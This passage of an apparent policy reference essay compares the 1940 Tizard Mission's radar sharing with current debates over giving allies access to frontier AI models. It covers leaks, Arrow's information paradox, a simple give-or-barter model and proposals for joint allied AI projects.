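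The workforce also differs. Tizard's colleagues at Wembley and Birmingham worked for one government at war, whereas Zelikow and colleagues stress that leading AI staff come from many countries and must believe their work makes more than one country safer. An order that bars foreigners from an AI model therefore also bars some of the people who built it.

### Copies and leaks

Bell needed a sample, drawings and long experience of making vacuum tubes to copy a magnetron. Copying model weights takes no manufacturing, although running them still takes chips and electricity. Zelikow and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, others can strip out the safeguards. Belfield (2024) judged in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at the third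 level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a hostile state takes the fourth or fifth.

Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, is a newer kind of leak. An enemy could learn a radar set's wavelength from its pulses, but that did not help him build a magnetron. Distillation requires a great many answers, so the main risk comes from ordinary paying customers, wherever they live. Lending a model to a small team of British government testers adds very little to that risk.

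The testers present a different risk, because a model may have weaker safeguards before release and one dishonest person with access could do serious harm. Belfield writes that Klaus Fuchs "haunts" discussions of allied projects, and suggests keeping the computers in the United States under American security staff. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* examines ways to give outside testers secure access, and warns against letting security concerns obstruct safety-critical work.

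Hill's argument that staying ahead mattered more than secrecy is stronger for a technology that becomes outdated faster. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best models on cybersecurity tasks, so a stolen model would lose much of its value within a year. But delay also does more harm, because an ally that waits three months for a new model may lose about half the time in which that model is better than anything it could download.

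### Why secrets are hard to barter

The kind of difficulty Pirie met over the bombsight is well known in economics. Arrow (1962) observes in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that information is often expensive to discover and very cheap to pass on. Anyone who buys it can reproduce it, so the seller's monopoly may end with the first sale. The buyer, meanwhile, does not know what the information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost".

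With complete property rights, a seller could show a buyer information and still charge for its use. Arrow thought no law could make these rights complete, because a piece of information is hard to define sharply and any productive use reveals part of it. He expected buyers to rely instead on rough guides, such as the average value of similar information in the past. Admiral Bowen did this in July 1940, when he doubted British radar because he thought British naval engineering was backward.

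Arrow also notes that an owner who keeps a secret may use it less well than others would. Britain was in this position in 1940, when it had the magnetron but few factories to make it.

Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues that the paradox is overstated because a buyer can often know beforehand whether information would be relevant to him. He cannot know whether the seller really has it and will disclose it honestly. In some respects, this describes 1940 better than the paradox does. The congressmen who listened to Pirie knew what a good bombsight was for but doubted that Britain had one. Bell's engineers had the same kind of doubt when the X-ray showed eight cavities and the drawings showed six.

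A company that sells a closed model over the internet mostly avoids the problem of having to reveal a secret before a buyer can value it. Customers can try the model on their own work, judge what its answers are worth and pay for more, without getting a copy of it. Bartering access is therefore much easier than bartering radar was. The problem remains for training methods, which a buyer could not inspect without learning them. It also affects AISI, because a tester who tells a company where a flaw lies has already given away the finding. Britain is again disclosing first and hoping for something in return, this time access to the next model.

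Arrow's argument also contains a reason against free sharing that hardly applied in 1940. Information costs so little to pass on that its most efficient price is close to zero, but at that price nobody has a commercial reason to produce it. The British government would have paid for radar research whatever happened to the results. AI companies pay for research largely out of sales and investment, so requiring them to give models away would reduce the money for the next ones.

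### A simple model of giving and bartering

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary. A country with a secret can give it to an ally at once, or refuse to hand it over until the ally agrees to a return. The value of each choice depends on six quantities:

- V is what the owner gains from the ally's use of the secret.
- R is the value of the return.
- p is the chance that the ally makes a return without having promised one.
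- q is the chance of a leak, and L is what a leak would cost.
- d is the chance that bargaining ends in a deal.

Giving first is worth V + pR − qL

Barter is worth d(V + R − qL)

If the owner gives the technology away, the ally is certain to have the use of it but may give nothing back. If the owner barters, it gets both the ally's use and the return if there is a deal, and neither if there is not. Suppose R is 30, p is 0.5, q is 0.1, L is 100 and d is 0.6. If V is 40, giving is worth 40 + 15 − 10 = 45 and barter is worth 0.6 × 60 = 36, so giving is better. If V is only 10, giving is worth 15 and barter 18, so barter is better. The two are equal when V is 17.5.

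Rearranging the formulas shows why. Giving is better when

(1 − d)(V − qL) > (d − p)R

The left side is what the owner loses, on average, when talks fail and the ally never uses the secret. The right side is the extra return the owner can expect from bargaining. If an ally is as likely to reciprocate freely as to agree to a deal, the owner gains nothing by bargaining, and giving the secret is better whenever the ally's use of it is worth more than the risk of a leak.

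In 1940 V was large, because Britain wanted American radar sets for its own war, and d was small, because years of asking for the Norden bombsight had produced no deal. Hill was guessing about p. L was enormous for Enigma. If L rises to 1,000 and V stays at 40, giving is worth −45 and barter −18, so the owner does best to keep the secret. In December 1942 the American committee treated V as close to zero, since Britain was not going to build atomic plants during the war.

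Giving an ally access to a closed AI model instead of its weights changes two of the numbers. It lowers q, the risk of a leak. With q at 0.02 instead of 0.1, and V, the gain from the ally's use, at a modest 10, giving is worth 23 and barter 22.8, so giving is slightly better. The owner can also stop access if the ally does nothing in return, which should raise p. By this reasoning, the United States has a better case for letting AISI test models early than Britain had for releasing the magnetron, provided that Washington sees some value in AISI's work.

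The model ignores the time spent bargaining, during which a secret may lose value. It also ignores the possibility that an ally's use of the secret harms the owner, which would make V negative. Cherwell feared this when he warned Churchill about a bomb plant under someone else's control. Finally, the model treats a country as a single decision-maker. With AI, much of V goes to a company as revenue, while the government answers for a leak, so the two can disagree even when they use the same numbers.

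### Four positions on access

People who favour early sharing now argue much as Hill did. They say allied networks run much of the same software, so defenders everywhere should get the best models quickly. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that the leaders talked at their June meeting about access for "trusted partners", which could help those partners strengthen their cyber defences. Anthropic had already begun something like this. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that less than two weeks before the June order, the company announced it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen countries.

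There is also a commercial argument. Fortune (2026) held that even a temporary ban had taught customers that it might be unwise to rely on American models for anything essential. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* introduces a report he wrote with Winter-Levy and two others on how Washington could promote AI exports to its allies. Sharing AI through sales would resemble the cash purchases of 1940 more than Lend-Lease.

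Opponents of early sharing say the models that help defenders also help attackers, and that closing an account does not undo a cyberattack. This objection has some force, because German engineers who captured a magnetron still had to design and build radar sets around it, whereas a criminal with a stolen login could use a hacking model the same day. But it is a better argument for checking who gets access than for excluding an ally's government.

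A second group would share on conditions. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use AI in international bargaining, separates "benefit-sharing", which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from "power-sharing", which shifts it. An American owner could offer an ally a model one to three generations old, a model that does only one job, or a newer one that runs slowly under supervision. In return, the ally might agree to stop dangerous AI systems from spreading. The essay cites as a precedent the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped to rebuild Western Europe after 1945. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) similarly proposes that the British and American AI safety institutes share some categories of test results with their counterparts elsewhere, withhold others and judge the rest case by case.

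Tizard had few ways to limit the capability he shared, since he could hardly have given the Americans a weaker magnetron. With AI, allies might not believe promises to share the benefits. *Sharing the AI Windfall* says that a country's record matters, and that a government with a decisive lead in AI might be able to break its word with few consequences. The promise of atomic collaboration in the Hyde Park memorandum lasted less than two years. Access to American models stopped and restarted twice in 2026.

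Conditions can also become demands for loyalty. *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (Leicht) describes a strategy in which great powers attach conditions to AI exports to tie smaller countries to them and shut out a rival. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, August 2026) reported a leaked State Department letter telling 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. Britain put no comparable condition on the United States in 1940, and was in no position to do so.

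The case for keeping the lead at home is that American companies and investors built the models, that rivals can catch up quickly once they can study them, and that each foreign user adds some risk. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes a White House that judges allies by how much they can help the United States win the AI race. The committee of December 1942 reasoned similarly when it tied the exchange of atomic information to what Britain could contribute to the war.

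It is less clear that this policy explains the June order. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home, chose export controls as the strongest tool available, and did not seriously consider allies. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* also calls it plausible that officials wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using Fable 5. If so, allies risk being overlooked as well as deliberately excluded, and a permanent American obligation to consult them would help more than a general statement of friendship.

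Critics reply that withholding a technology does not achieve its aim when the ally has another supplier. According to the German Marshall Fund, Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. In 1940 the Americans could not have bought a 10-kilowatt magnetron from anyone but Britain. An export ban on Fable 5 therefore denies allies less than a British refusal would have denied the Americans, and it gives allies a reason to start using Chinese models.

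Finally, some writers want allies to build their own frontier models. Abecassis and colleagues, who include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argue that countries without such models must either depend on someone who can cut them off or fall behind. They expect the computers for a leading model to cost $20.6 billion by 2028 and one training run $6.6 billion, which several countries could afford together. They admit that a continuing programme would cost more than any one country could sustain. Leicht estimates that a competitive allied laboratory would cost about $500 billion, and he doubts that governments will find the money. In RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, Broderick McDonald and two co-authors argue that a country like Britain or Canada does not need the very best model, because most of the benefit comes from using a good one in factories, hospitals and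 shipping.

The history of the bomb partly supports the case for allies building their own AI models, since Britain regained access to American weapon designs only after it had made its own. But a bomb design stays useful for decades, whereas an AI model is out of date within about a year, so the allies would have to keep paying to develop new ones. They would also need American chips at the start, and Washington could refuse to sell them.

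### Proposals for joint projects

Several of these writers have put forward plans for a shared institution.

| Proposal | Members | What they would pool | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The United States, its allies and AI companies | Money, chips and staff to train frontier models | Mainly the US government |
| Zelikow and colleagues | The United States and Britain at first | Tests for dangerous abilities, and defences against them | Civilian government institutes |
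| Sofi | The United States, Britain and Australia | Use of American government supercomputers | The US government, under agreed tiers |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Allied countries without the United States | Computing, researchers and data | The members together |
| guywj | Allied countries without the United States | Control over parts of the chip supply chain | The members together |

Belfield models his plan on the F-35 fighter, which an American company builds with money and parts from several allies. A partner's tier depends on its contribution and affects how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft. Belfield compares an allied AI project with a purely American one and with leaving the work to companies. He ranks the allied project first on five of seven tests, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. He also thinks allies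 who were shut out could threaten to start a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, though he doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk losing American military protection to do it.

The plan from guywj is a cheaper first step towards a joint laboratory. Allies would agree to use their chokepoints together in negotiations for access. If the coalition held, it could later build models, and if it broke up, its members would have learned that without spending $500 billion. The plan is sensible, but it would not show whether the allies could build a competitive model. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that middle powers can keep some freedom of choice by acting together.

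Zelikow and colleagues make the most modest proposal. Their small circle would begin with the partnership between the American and British testing institutes. They warn against extending it automatically to the other Five Eyes members, because that alliance grew out of codebreaking. An outer circle would include the countries that supply chips and equipment. This plan is the easiest to carry out, but it depends on Washington wanting the British institute to see new models early, which the White House request of September 2026 put in doubt for several weeks.

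Most of these authors make historical comparisons, usually with the atomic bomb. Sofi opens with the allied scientists at Los Alamos and says winning the war required their countries to pool their abilities. He leaves out that American officials had recommended excluding the British from bomb design a few months before Roosevelt agreed to admit them. Belfield uses the Manhattan Project as a warning and says it gave allies no part in decisions. That is too strong, because the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a seat on a committee and a right to be asked before the bomb was used. Under Belfield's own plan, allies would be consulted but have no formal vote, which is less than Churchill obtained.

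Zelikow and colleagues use the precedent more carefully. They recall that the nuclear partnership between America and Britain was close at first, broke down and was eventually repaired, and they reject plans that would formally divide countries into nuclear-style "haves" and "have nots". Abecassis and colleagues look mainly to peacetime European examples, the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. None of these proposals bases its argument on the Tizard Mission, although the mission would support Zelikow and colleagues' argument well. Like their small circle, the mission began with a few specialists who showed each other working equipment and test results, and the two governments wrote most of the rules afterwards.
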